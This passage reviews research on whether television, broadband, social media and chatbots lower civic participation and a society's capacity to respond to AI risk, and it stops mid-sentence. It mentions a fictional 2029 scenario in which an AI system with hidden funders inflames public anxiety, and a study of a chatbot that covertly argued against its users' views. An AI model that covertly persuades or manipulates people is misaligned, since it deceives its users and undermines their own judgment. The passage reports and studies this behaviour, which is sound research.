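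Distraction that cuts public pressure from 0.8 to 0.6 does not change the response, because expertise is still the limit. But if each ingredient makes the others more useful, so that the scores multiply, the response falls from 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12 to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, a quarter lower. Much of the disagreement is about which formula is closer to the truth. A third possibility is that public pressure raises the other scores over time, since legislators tend to fund the agencies that voters care about.

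There are good reasons to think that something other than engagement-maximizing technology limits a society's response to AI risk. Voters can demand safe AI, but they can't decide which tests a model should pass. Companies can pay people to follow a bill through every committee, long after most voters have moved on. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) described factions in the debate, some motivated by business revenue and others by national security, whose conflicting demands made it harder to deal with the technology. Rivalry between countries also weakens public pressure. A government that fears falling behind may refuse limits that most of its citizens want, and those citizens have no vote in the rival country.

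Some of the work is also too technical for public campaigns. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that critical infrastructure in the US is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. A power grid's operators, engineers and regulators are best placed to fix a weakness in its control system, and most voters would never hear about the weakness.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer some of the best support for this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They see alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, as only one of many defenses. They call resilience the most neglected defense and want it to become central. They also see existing institutions as a source of stability,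 but think they need serious reform.

In medicine, for example, some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the useful question is how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. The same approach to AI risk would mean looking for the agency or procedure that is too slow and trying to fix it, whether or not the public is paying attention.

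However, Kapoor and colleagues do not argue that public attention is unimportant. Their essay doesn't rank attention against expertise or lobbying, and it lists "political pushback" among the things that can reduce AI's impact, alongside regulation, professional norms and organizational inertia. The claim that mass attention is not the limiting factor goes further than their essay does. Legislators also rarely take on a difficult institutional reform that no voter has asked for.

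One can blame both institutions and distraction. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that people find harmful uses of a new technology more easily than helpful ones, and that laws and cultural norms, among other things, help a society absorb the shock. They think society can no longer absorb these shocks consistently, but they also say that social media and the attention economy "wrecked our brains".

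People can also pay attention to AI and draw the wrong conclusion. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued in February that the political left had largely refused to take AI seriously and had persuaded itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore. Someone who reads about AI every day and decides it is all marketing isn't distracted, and spending less time on a phone would not change their mind.

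### An aroused public and the wrong rules

More public pressure could even make policy worse. The political scientist David Altman imagines such a case, set in 2029, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). An AI system backed by hidden funders finds and inflames public anxiety about immigration in a European country. It drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportation and organizes the collection of signatures in days, which once took activists years. Participation rises, but after the measure passes with 58% of the vote, a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

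The scenario is fictional, and its public is deceived as well as stirred up. But a sincere public can also ask for harmful rules. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Butterick (2026) complains in *Big AI to humanity* that AI catastrophe scenarios about rogue machines and superviruses mostly express fear and don't show a path to realistic policy. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, so he has his own quarrel with the industry.

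Still, if the public loses interest, companies and security agencies will continue to influence the rules, and they can get them wrong too. Someone who makes this objection needs to show that rules made under public pressure would be worse than those made without it.

### Earlier alarms

Eighteenth-century critics warned that novels would corrupt young readers. In 1941, the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Television and video games caused similar alarm. If people react this way to almost every new medium, their alarm about chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots are harmful.

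Ambrose makes a current version of this argument for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Ambrose says that every wave of technology triggers a legislative reflex to "protect the children", and advises legislators not to set time limits on chatbots, talk of "addiction" or scapegoat sycophancy. These rules would most directly affect engagement maximization, and companies that profit from engagement have an obvious interest in avoiding them, though the argument could still be right. Ambrose also concedes that recent deaths and violence show a clear need for effective regulation, and supports parental controls and safeguards for conversations about suicide.

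The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, on AI and elections, warns that exaggerated accounts of AI's influence could lead to poor policy and reduce trust in democracy. People who believe AI has already rigged their elections may see little point in voting for AI safeguards.

But some of the old alarms were partly right. Ash and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Gentzkow's finding that the arrival of television in the US reduced political knowledge and voter turnout. Most of the other alarms were about crime and the morals of children, so the fact that they proved wrong is weak evidence about political participation. Societies also adapted to new media partly because people worried about its effects. After US senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993, the industry introduced age ratings.

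A country can take 30 years to adjust to television without lasting damage from the delay. But if the important decisions about AI come within the next decade, a temporary loss of public attention could do permanent harm. The record of past alarms is a reason to ask the critics for strong evidence, but it can't show that they are wrong this time.

### Where the three views part

The critics, the people who expect technology to mobilize citizens and the people who think attention matters little disagree on several questions that evidence could answer:

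1. When an engaging medium reaches a community, do people there take less part in associations and elections? The critics expect a fall. Those who expect mobilization predict no change or a rise.
2. Does using a feed or a chatbot make a person more or less likely to vote, protest or contact an official, and does the answer depend on whether the product agitates or soothes?
3. After a chatbot has comforted someone about a public problem, does that person do less about it, or more?
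4. Do chatbots replace time with other people, or do people mostly use them when they would have been alone anyway?
5. When attached users and the families of people harmed by chatbots organize, what do they ask for? If they win new rules, do those rules help with dangers that have no victims yet?
6. As people use AI more, do they worry about it less or give it less weight when they vote? If concern and salience both rise along with use, the critics have to argue that they would have risen faster without it.
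7. When public pressure over AI changes while expertise, lobbying and foreign rivalry stay much the same, does policy change too, and does it get better at dealing with the serious dangers?

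## Television, broadband and civic life

Television held people's attention for hours a day long before feeds or chatbots existed. Much of what it offered was light entertainment, so it resembles soothing products more than agitating ones. Researchers also have decades of elections and surveys from after its arrival, which they don't yet have for chatbots. Most of this evidence concerns the second and third links in the critics' chain, which run from heavy use to lower participation.

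Robert Putnam made the best-known case against television in *Bowling Alone* (2000). He thought its rise had played a major role in the decline of organized social groups in the United States. He expected news to make viewers more engaged in civic life and light entertainment to make them less so.

Putnam's claim that television weakened civic life was hard to test by comparing heavy and light viewers. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken gives the example of a village whose head is bad at organizing social groups. People there might watch more television because there is little else to do, and a survey would wrongly suggest that television had reduced participation in the groups. Putnam acknowledged that causal evidence was scarce. He relied on one study of three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. With so few communities, a single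 local event, such as a factory closing, could produce the whole difference between them.

### American counties

The United States licensed commercial television in July 1941, but the war stopped companies from building new stations. From 1948 to 1952 the regulator also froze new licenses because stations in neighboring markets were interfering with each other. Some places therefore got television more than ten years before others, partly for reasons unrelated to their politics. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used these delays to estimate television's effect on voting in 3,081 counties.

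The first cities to get television were large and rich, and their voting habits might have been changing anyway. Gentzkow dealt with this by using the fact that city stations also reached rural counties. Chicago's stations reached Cook County, which was 99% urban, but also Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population and 27 people per square mile. He could compare places like Newton with equally rural counties that happened to be too far from an early station to receive its signal.

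Turnout in midterm congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points for each decade that a county had television. In presidential years the estimated drop was a third as large and could have been due to chance. Gentzkow calculated that by 1970 television had lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 points in midterm elections and 3.1 points in presidential ones. That would explain about half of the decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s and a quarter of the decline in presidential turnout.

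The totals depend heavily on the model. Other versions gave estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points for off-year elections, and Gentzkow advised "a great deal of caution" about the totals. The direction of the effect is more certain. He divided the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics, including population, density and income, and repeated the analysis in each of the 18 groups. The estimate was negative in every group and statistically significant in all but one.

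Gentzkow thinks television lowered turnout by leaving people less informed. The evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes until 1963, and in the early 1950s network radio carried about seven times as much scheduled news as network television. When television reached a market, people read fewer newspapers and listened less to the radio. In a 1952 survey, respondents in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those running for Congress. Off-year turnout also fell more in television markets that contained many congressional districts, where a station had less time for each race.

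This supports Putnam on voting, but it doesn't show that every medium that holds attention lowers turnout. Gentzkow points to evidence that radio raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. Radio was entertaining too, but it carried more politics than television, and people could listen to it while they read. What a new medium replaces, and how much news it carries, may matter more than how many hours people spend on it. If so, a general-purpose assistant that people use to look things up might not lower turnout as television did, even if they use it heavily.

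### Javanese villages

Gentzkow measured votes, not club membership, for which detailed American records from the 1950s are scarce. Olken measured it in Indonesia, using data he collected in 2003 and 2004 from more than 600 villages in East and Central Java. Mountains there block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. His surveyors asked the head of each hamlet to list every group that met there, from Koran study circles to savings clubs. The average village had 179 groups, or one for every 15 adults.

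People spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio for each extra channel their village could receive. Olken could not separate television from radio, because places with good reception for one usually had good reception for the other. Each extra channel was also associated with 7% fewer groups in the village and 11% lower attendance at their meetings. Residents reported taking part in about 4% fewer types of group per extra channel, although the drop in the number of meetings they reported could have been due to chance.

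Fourteen minutes a day is about 21 hours over three months. The average adult went to about 11 meetings in that time, so an 11% fall is little more than one meeting. Even if that meeting lasted three hours, at least 18 of the 21 hours came from something else, such as work, sleep or doing nothing. A medium can weaken civic life even when most of the time people spend on it comes from other activities, so hours of use are a poor guide to how much participation it displaces.

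Time may not be the whole explanation. The share of people who said that people in general can be trusted fell by nearly 4 percentage points with each additional channel, from an average of 25%. The losses also varied by type of group, with the largest in those tied to village government, such as neighborhood associations, school committees and volunteer work on public facilities. Savings clubs, which many households use in place of a bank, became 14% less common. Religious, health and women's groups showed no clear change. Villagers did not make up for the loss by visiting friends more, and they may have visited less.

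Olken checked the result with national surveys. Until 1993, Indonesians outside the capital could receive only the state channel without special equipment. Private channels then spread unevenly. By 2003, each new channel had lowered by 2.4 percentage points the chance that a person took part in any social organization over three months. He could not test the effect on voting, because 99% of the Javanese respondents said they had voted in the last parliamentary election.

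### Italy's entertainment channels

A case from Italy comes closest to separating the effects of entertainment from those of other television. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman who later became prime minister, built the Mediaset network in the early 1980s. Italian law allowed private stations to broadcast only locally, so he bought local stations and had them all show the same programs. The network reached about half the population by 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, and had no news program until 1991. The state broadcaster mostly showed news, educational programs and political talk shows.

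*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places that got Mediaset early with places that got it late. According to the 2017 working paper, the early places had Mediaset for about seven years during the 1980s and the late ones for about four. The comparison therefore measures the effect of roughly three extra years of light entertainment rather than the effect of having commercial television at all.

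They began by estimating how strong the signal was in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities in 1985, using the location and power of every transmitter and a model of how hills weaken broadcasts. They then estimated how strong it would have been with no hills in the way. Two towns can have the same hill-free signal but different actual ones, because of the shape of the ground between them and the transmitter. The main equation, slightly simplified, was:

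vote share = β × actual signal + γ × hill-free signal + controls

Here β is the effect of a stronger signal among towns that would have had equal signals on flat ground. The controls included terrain, income and schooling, and the researchers compared only towns in the same small electoral district and local labor market. As a check, they applied these adjustments to five elections from 1976 to 1992, before Berlusconi ran for office, and found no clear relationship between signal strength and voting.

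In 1994, when Berlusconi's party Forza Italia first ran, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised its share of the vote by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in the next four elections, through 2008. In 2013 it vanished, but the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo, did half a point better in places with early access. The two parties had little ideology in common, but both had a famous media personality as leader and used simple, populist language. Durante and colleagues therefore think early viewers had become more open to that style of politics, rather than to the right in particular.

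Mediaset's entertainment television did not keep Italians from voting. Its estimated effect on turnout was slightly positive in all six elections from 1994 to 2013, but clearly different from zero only in 2013.

Surveys of more than 10,000 voters suggest that Mediaset influenced two age groups for different reasons. People aged 55 or over in 1985 became 10 points more likely to vote for Forza Italia where the signal was one standard deviation stronger. Entertainment programs had made them loyal to Mediaset's channels, and they were 17 points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset once it started newscasts, which favored Berlusconi. This is an early example of attachment to a provider affecting politics, though these viewers were attached to a set of channels rather than an AI companion.

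Children under 10 in 1985 became 8 points more likely to vote for the party as adults. Durante and colleagues also found that these children were later 13 points less likely to say they were interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association. In tests given in 2012, they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. Census records fit the finding on associations. Signal strength was unrelated to the number of voluntary associations in 1981, but places with a strong early signal had fewer by 1991 and 2001.

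The test scores are the weakest of these results, and the civic results don't depend on them. The numeracy estimate is a loss of 15.5 points on a 500-point scale, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 30, and the literacy result barely differs from chance. In military records for nearly 1.4 million men born between 1973 and 1978, a stronger signal lowered a general intelligence score by only 0.04 on a seven-point scale. The score came from a personality test and is a noisy measure of ability, but such a small effect in such a large sample suggests that the harm to most children's thinking was slight.

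### More choice, less accidental news

The political scientist Markus Prior argued in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that the important change was the amount of choice, an explanation that would cover both Mediaset and the internet. When only a few channels exist and all of them show news at the same hour, people who dislike politics still watch some news. Once they can get a film channel, they watch that instead, while people who like politics get more news channels and watch more news than before.

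As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people each watch 30 minutes of news a day because nothing else is on. When cable arrives, the 50 who like news start watching 60 minutes, and the other 50 stop watching it. The average is still 30 minutes, so a survey that reports only averages would show no change. Turnout could still fall, because the people who like news were likely to vote anyway, while the others may have voted only because the news reminded them that an election mattered.

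Prior tested this with a survey that asked 2,358 US residents which kinds of program they preferred. A taste for entertainment predicted low political knowledge and not voting more strongly among people with cable television or internet access than among people without either. The survey supports his mechanism but can't rule out other explanations, since people choose whether to pay for cable.

If he is right, a country could have plenty of expert coverage of AI and a well-informed minority that follows it, while most people hear almost nothing. The country's ability to respond would then depend on whether that minority can get others to act. Feeds might soften the effect, since they show some news to people who did not look for it. A companion chatbot mostly talks about whatever its user brings up, so its users could come across even less news by accident than cable viewers did.

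### Broadband and turnout

High-speed internet offered both more news and more entertainment, so its effect on voting was hard to predict. German telephone companies first supplied it through old telephone lines, which could not carry a strong enough signal in almost a third of West German municipalities. In the East, a technical mistake in the 1990s left 11% of the population without access. *E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) compared these places with similar ones that could get broadband. It used data from about 12,000 municipalities to measure how voting changed between elections in 1995–1999 and in 2004–2008.

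Falck and colleagues found that broadband lowered turnout in West Germany but had no detectable effect in the East. In an earlier version of their paper, they described the effect in the West as small. Turnout in Germany fell by 8.4 points between the two periods, but broadband can't have caused all of that, since turnout fell in the East too.

The likely mechanism is that people with broadband watched less television, which was Germans' main source of news about national politics, especially in the West. They also spent more time on entertainment. Newspaper circulation did not fall. Half a century earlier, in the 1950s, television had played the opposite role in America by drawing people away from more informative media. The German elections came before social media mattered in the country's campaigns, so the result applies to web pages and not to ranked feeds.

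In Italy, such an effect reversed. In *Politics 2.0* (2018), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio compared municipalities whose position in the old telephone network made broadband cheaper or more expensive to provide. Broadband reduced turnout in parliamentary elections up to 2008, but in the same years it helped local protest groups form online and raised turnout in national referendums. When those groups united as the Five Star Movement and ran for parliament, the loss of turnout essentially disappeared. Many of the missing voters had apparently been dissatisfied with the existing parties, and came back when a new one recruited them online.

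*Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* (Poy and Schueller, 2016), a smaller Italian study, found that a local policy extending broadband raised turnout in national parliamentary elections, with no initial decline. The policy also moved votes between parties, though probably not for long. One possible reason for the difference from Germany, suggested by the paper's title, is that by then people could use the internet to organize and argue as well as to read. Those who expect technology to mobilize people make the same argument, and the Italian evidence on turnout supports them. It doesn't show that the new participation makes a country better at dealing with danger.

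### Size, persistence and the quality of government

The experimental results are more consistent for associations than for elections. Television weakened organized groups in both Indonesia and Italy. Turnout fell in the US after television arrived and in West Germany after broadband arrived. In Italy, turnout did not fall after Mediaset arrived, and after broadband it fell at first and then recovered. The historical evidence therefore better supports a prediction that chatbots will reduce membership in local groups than a prediction that they will reduce turnout.

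Most of the effects are small by the usual standards of social science. Gentzkow's estimate of 5.6 points of off-year turnout is about 0.11 standard deviations if roughly half the electorate votes, though that could still decide a close election. His estimate is for television, which spread from almost no homes to nearly nine in ten within about fifteen years and which the average household watched for more than five hours a day. Far fewer people now use chatbots for emotional support, so an effect of similar size from that use alone would be surprising.

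How long a medium's effects last seems to depend partly on how old people are when they first use it. Three extra years of Mediaset still influenced votes more than two decades later, partly because people who were children in 1985 reached voting age as older viewers died. Turnout in Italy fell after broadband arrived but recovered within a few years, once a party gave nonvoters a reason to return. If chatbots follow the same pattern, heavy use by children is a greater long-term worry than heavy use by adults, though it would have little effect on public pressure on AI policy until those children can vote.

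There is much less evidence that any of this made governments perform worse. Olken looked for it directly in villages that were each building a road with public money. Each village held open meetings where the builders had to account for their spending. Surveyors attended the meetings, and engineers later dug samples out of the roads to estimate their actual cost. On average, about a quarter of the money was missing.

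Each extra television channel lowered attendance at these meetings by about 3%. But just as many people spoke, they were as likely to raise problems of corruption, and no more of the money went missing. In most of Olken's comparisons, slightly less went missing, though that result was not robust. In a separate experiment in the same villages, he had organizers send out extra invitations to the meetings, which raised participation but didn't clearly reduce the losses. Perhaps ordinary villagers could not tell how much gravel was under the surface. If so, the meetings were limited by a lack of expertise, and the small drop in attendance made no difference.

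The best evidence on the other side is *Internet and Politics* (2019), a British study by Alessandro Gavazza, Mattia Nardotto and Tommaso Valletti. They found that broadband drew people away from newspapers and radio and lowered turnout in local elections, mostly among younger and less educated people. Local governments in areas with more broadband then taxed and spent less, particularly on services aimed at less educated voters. The researchers call this last finding suggestive. We would expect this pattern if officials pay less attention to people who stop voting, though lower spending doesn't necessarily mean worse government.

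Mediaset may also have changed who governed Italy. Berlusconi's coalition won the 1994 and 2001 elections. Durante and colleagues estimate that without Mediaset's entertainment programs in the 1980s, it would have won 18 fewer district seats in 1994 and 40 fewer in 2001. They assumed the lost votes would have gone to the largest rival coalition, and they did not measure how well either side would have governed.

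None of these governments faced a danger like loss of control over AI. A village road has a budget, a finish date and a surface that engineers can dig up, so someone can find missing money even if nobody comes to the meeting. Where no one can check the result until it is too late, public pressure might matter more than it did in Java, or it might matter less because the public can't judge the work.

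## Social media, chatbots and political participation

Gentzkow and Olken could observe what happened to whole communities over many years, but not how television affected individual viewers. Deactivation experiments on social media show more clearly whether a product changes its users' behavior, but they last only weeks or months.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before an election

The largest deactivation experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups were off the platform for the first week, so the trial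 compares staying off for the next five weeks with using the platform normally.

Some people logged in anyway. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers therefore scored how fully each person had left:

D = (C − U) / C

Here U is the share of days on which the person used the platform, and C is the control group's average. D is 1 for someone who never logged in and 0 for someone who used the platform as often as the average control member. The published effects are estimates of what happens when D goes from 0 to 1. If U is 15% and C is 90%, D is 0.83, so a raw difference of 0.14 standard deviations between the groups becomes an effect of about 0.17.

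Leaving Facebook lowered political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090. The researchers counted how many of six things people said they did: attending a protest or rally, giving money to a candidate or political organization, signing an online petition, trying to convince someone how to vote, posting about politics online, and talking about politics with someone they knew. If the standard deviation were 1.5 acts (an invented figure), leaving Facebook would mean about one fewer act for every four people.

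Most of the drop came from fewer political posts and online petitions. Part of the drop is almost automatic, because people who have left Facebook can't post there. But they could have posted elsewhere, and they spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat.

Turnout did not measurably change. The estimates rule out an effect of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and state voting records matched what people reported. This is strong evidence that a few weeks of Facebook has little effect on users' turnout, but the trial was too short to reveal much about slower effects. Gentzkow estimated that television lowered midterm turnout by about 2 points per decade. At that rate, turnout would fall by about 0.02 points in five weeks, far too little for this trial to detect.

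People who left Facebook probably also knew less about the news. When asked to tell real recent events from invented ones, they scored 0.098 standard deviations lower, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor. They may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but that improvement could be due to chance. Their overall political knowledge did not clearly change.

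Williams worried that feeds distract people from what matters, but users who left Facebook did not turn to better sources. Control participants whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Those who left Facebook spent only about one extra minute a day on news apps, and about ten more on Instagram and other social apps. People who left Instagram moved more than half of the time they had spent there to other social apps. So the trial measures the effect of giving up one product while keeping its competitors, and giving up all engagement-maximizing products could have a quite different effect.

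Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research, and some of its employees took part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the project, calls the studies rigorous but says Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

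### Keeping the feed but changing the ranking

People who leave Facebook lose its engagement-maximizing ranking, but also their friends' posts, groups and event invitations. A companion experiment removed only the ranking, showing some users the newest posts first for three months. According to Iyer, these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political knowledge, polarization and turnout did not clearly change.

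Two other experiments in the project changed what people saw in their feeds. One removed reshared posts, which reduced political news in the feed and perhaps also people's knowledge of current events. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarization.

The experiment that showed people the newest posts first comes closest to testing engagement maximization, and its results count against the critics. The ranking kept people on the platform longer, but removing it did not make them better informed or more likely to vote. But the participants' friends still used ranked feeds and passed on what they found there, and politicians and publishers still wrote for the ranking that everyone else saw.

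### An earlier trial and a conflicting one

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports an earlier, smaller Facebook trial that Allcott and Gentzkow ran with two other economists before the 2018 midterm elections. Nearly 2,900 people took part, and those in the treatment group left Facebook for four weeks. They spent some of the time they gained with friends and family, and some watching television alone. Their knowledge of the news fell by about as much as in the larger 2020 trial.

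The two trials found different effects on polarization. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations, but in 2020 the researchers could rule out a change of 0.04 or more. Allcott and colleagues suggest that political argument was so widespread before the 2020 presidential election that leaving one platform made little difference. The trials' questions also covered different issues. If the 2018 result is right, Facebook can make it harder for people to agree on a danger, at least when political argument is less widespread.

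Both American trials found drawbacks to leaving. But *Does Facebook increase political participation?* (Theocharis and Lowe, 2016) found drawbacks to joining Facebook too. Theocharis and Lowe recruited young Greeks without an account and randomly assigned some of them to open one and keep it for a year. After six months, the new users reported less political and civic participation than the others, both online and offline.

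Critics would predict this result, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2020 trial. One possible explanation is that long-time users may lose contact with political friends and groups when they leave Facebook, while newcomers have few of these connections and may spend their first months looking at photos. Young people who had stayed off Facebook while their friends joined were also probably unusual. Both studies relied mostly on self-reports, although Allcott and colleagues could check votes and donations against public records.

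The Greek trial is a better guide than the American trials to the effect of starting to use a new product, as many people are now doing with chatbots. The American trials are more useful for estimating what would happen if a government or a parent made an established user stop.

### Creators who mostly don't talk about politics

What people watch on a platform may matter more than whether they have an account. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged people in three groups to follow five new creators, and gave a control group none. The first group's creators mainly discussed politics from a progressive point of view. The second group's creators made mostly apolitical videos, but each also made about ten nonpartisan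 videos on topics such as climate change and public health. The third group's creators almost never mentioned politics.

Because people often ignore recommendations, the researchers offered some participants nine quizzes, each worth $20, about the creators' nonpolitical content. These participants watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 55 to 75 in all, and spent about 10% more time on social media.

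All three groups learned more about politics than the control group, even the group that followed nonpolitical creators. Those who followed the political or mostly apolitical creators also became more liberal, by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the nonpolitical group. The mostly apolitical creators probably had a larger effect per political video than the political ones, and their viewers found them more informative and trustworthy. This resembles the accidental exposure to news that Prior thought people lost when they got cable television. A cooking channel that occasionally discussed AI safety might reach people who never read about it.

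Chmel and colleagues describe the gain in knowledge as greater political engagement, but they found no effect on voter registration, turnout, protest or various other political activities. Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, so there may have been few people left to mobilize to vote. But that doesn't explain why viewers were no more likely to attend protests.

The group with nonpolitical creators became more conservative. The researchers think this happened because these mostly liberal young people were spending more time on social media just as right-leaning content was becoming more common there. If so, a product can change its users' politics by keeping them online longer, even if they didn't come for political content.

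### Comparing users with non-users

Most research on social media and politics is observational. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, covers 496 articles. Digital media use tended to be associated with more political participation and more consumption of political information, and researchers often observed this in autocracies and emerging democracies. It was also associated with less political trust, more populism and more polarization, particularly in established democracies.

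The link between social media use and political participation is more consistent with the 2020 trial than with the Greek trial. But as Theocharis and Lowe pointed out, most earlier studies had surveyed people only once, so they could not establish whether social media use or political activity came first.

If the pattern is causal, social media has mixed effects on a society's capacity to respond to AI risk. In a country with little free press, it may help people notice a danger and demand action. In the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, it might increase participation but make people less able to agree on what to do, or less willing to trust the agency that carries it out.

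### When one person leaves and when everyone does

The 2020 trial seems to conflict with the studies of television, since leaving Facebook lowered participation while getting television also lowered it. Television and Facebook are different products, of course, but the studies also measured different things. Suppose that use runs from 0 (none) to 1 (normal use), and that a person's participation depends both on that person's own use and on everyone else's:

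participation = a × own use + b × everyone's use

A deactivation experiment changes one person's use and leaves everyone else's almost unchanged, so it measures the effect of a person's own use. Olken and Gentzkow compared whole communities, so they measured something closer to the combined effect of a person's own use and everyone else's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's own use of a platform changes their political activity by +0.17 (a), and use by the rest of their town changes it by −0.25 (b). If one person quits, their activity falls by 0.17, but if the whole town quits, each person's activity rises by 0.08. b could be negative if the platform took advertising from the local newspaper or drew volunteers away from clubs that non-users also attended. It could be positive if users invited non-users to protests. Allcott and colleagues warn that a trial like theirs can't capture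 such effects. b could also differ between feeds and chatbots, and no trial that assigns individuals one at a time can measure it.

If an online petition takes ten seconds to sign, a legislator has reason to give it less weight than a full public meeting. The 2020 trial found its clearest losses in online acts of this kind, and it did not measure whether any official noticed the acts. But some people may first hear about a cause through posts and petitions, so losing these could reduce attendance at meetings months later, after the trial has ended.

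### Asking a chatbot about politics

A chatbot usually responds to questions, so its effect on politics depends partly on whether people ask it about politics. Luettgau and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look up information relevant to their vote before the 2024 general election. Asked separately where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents named chatbots, far fewer than named television or social media.

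Among those who used chatbots for politics, 60% said this had no influence on whether they intended to vote. Of the rest, about four in five felt encouraged to vote and one in five felt discouraged. If 13% of voters used chatbots this way, about 4% of the electorate felt encouraged and 1% felt discouraged. These figures don't support the fear that chatbots keep people from voting, but they are only weak evidence that chatbots raise turnout. People who research an election were probably already likely to vote, and they may not know what influenced them.

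In the randomized trials where chatbots informed people about as well as search engines did, Luettgau and colleagues also found no difference between the two in whether people lost trust in institutions, experts or the media, or switched sides on an issue. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that concerns about chatbots in elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

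That is reasonable for people who look up political questions, but the critics worry more about people who never do. The researchers paid participants to investigate assigned topics. Someone who spends the same 18 minutes talking to a companion chatbot about a bad day at work learns nothing about the election, and the trial can't show how often this happens.

### From agreement to action

A chatbot could also increase participation by persuading people to act, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' UK petition trials. Their two experiments had 14,779 participants. The treatment group talked with an AI model for about seven minutes about one of eight petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked with a model about something nonpolitical. To count as having signed, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to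 receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

The experiments also measured acts that cost money or effort:

| Act | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition, first experiment | 12.8 percentage points more people |
| Signing the petition, second experiment | 19.7 points more people |
| Keeping a donation with the petition's organization and not switching it to another charity, first experiment | 11.3 points more people |
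| Directing charity earnings to the petition's organization, second experiment | 6.1 points more people |
| Giving up part of a bonus payment, first experiment | 4.9% more of the bonus, or about 8 pence |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, first experiment | 2.3 more clicks |

People were much more willing to sign or redirect a donation than to give up their own money or make an effort. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but 8 pence and two clicks are small amounts. The result for clicking was also no longer statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty. None of the acts took an evening or carried any personal risk. The experiments show that a chatbot can quickly collect signatures for AI safeguards from people who already favor them, but not that it can get those people to attend a public meeting.

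Conversations that changed more minds did not produce more petition signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, so researchers can't use it to predict whether people will act.

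Donations are an exception. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with debate champions and professional canvassers. In one of its studies, AI models got people to give more real money to Save the Children than human persuaders did. Most movements need money, so AI persuasion could help a campaign for AI safety, or a company's campaign against it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained a month later. It did not show that people acted on their new opinions.

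### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

People in these experiments took part in a conversation meant to persuade them, but ordinary users mostly come to a chatbot for other reasons. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

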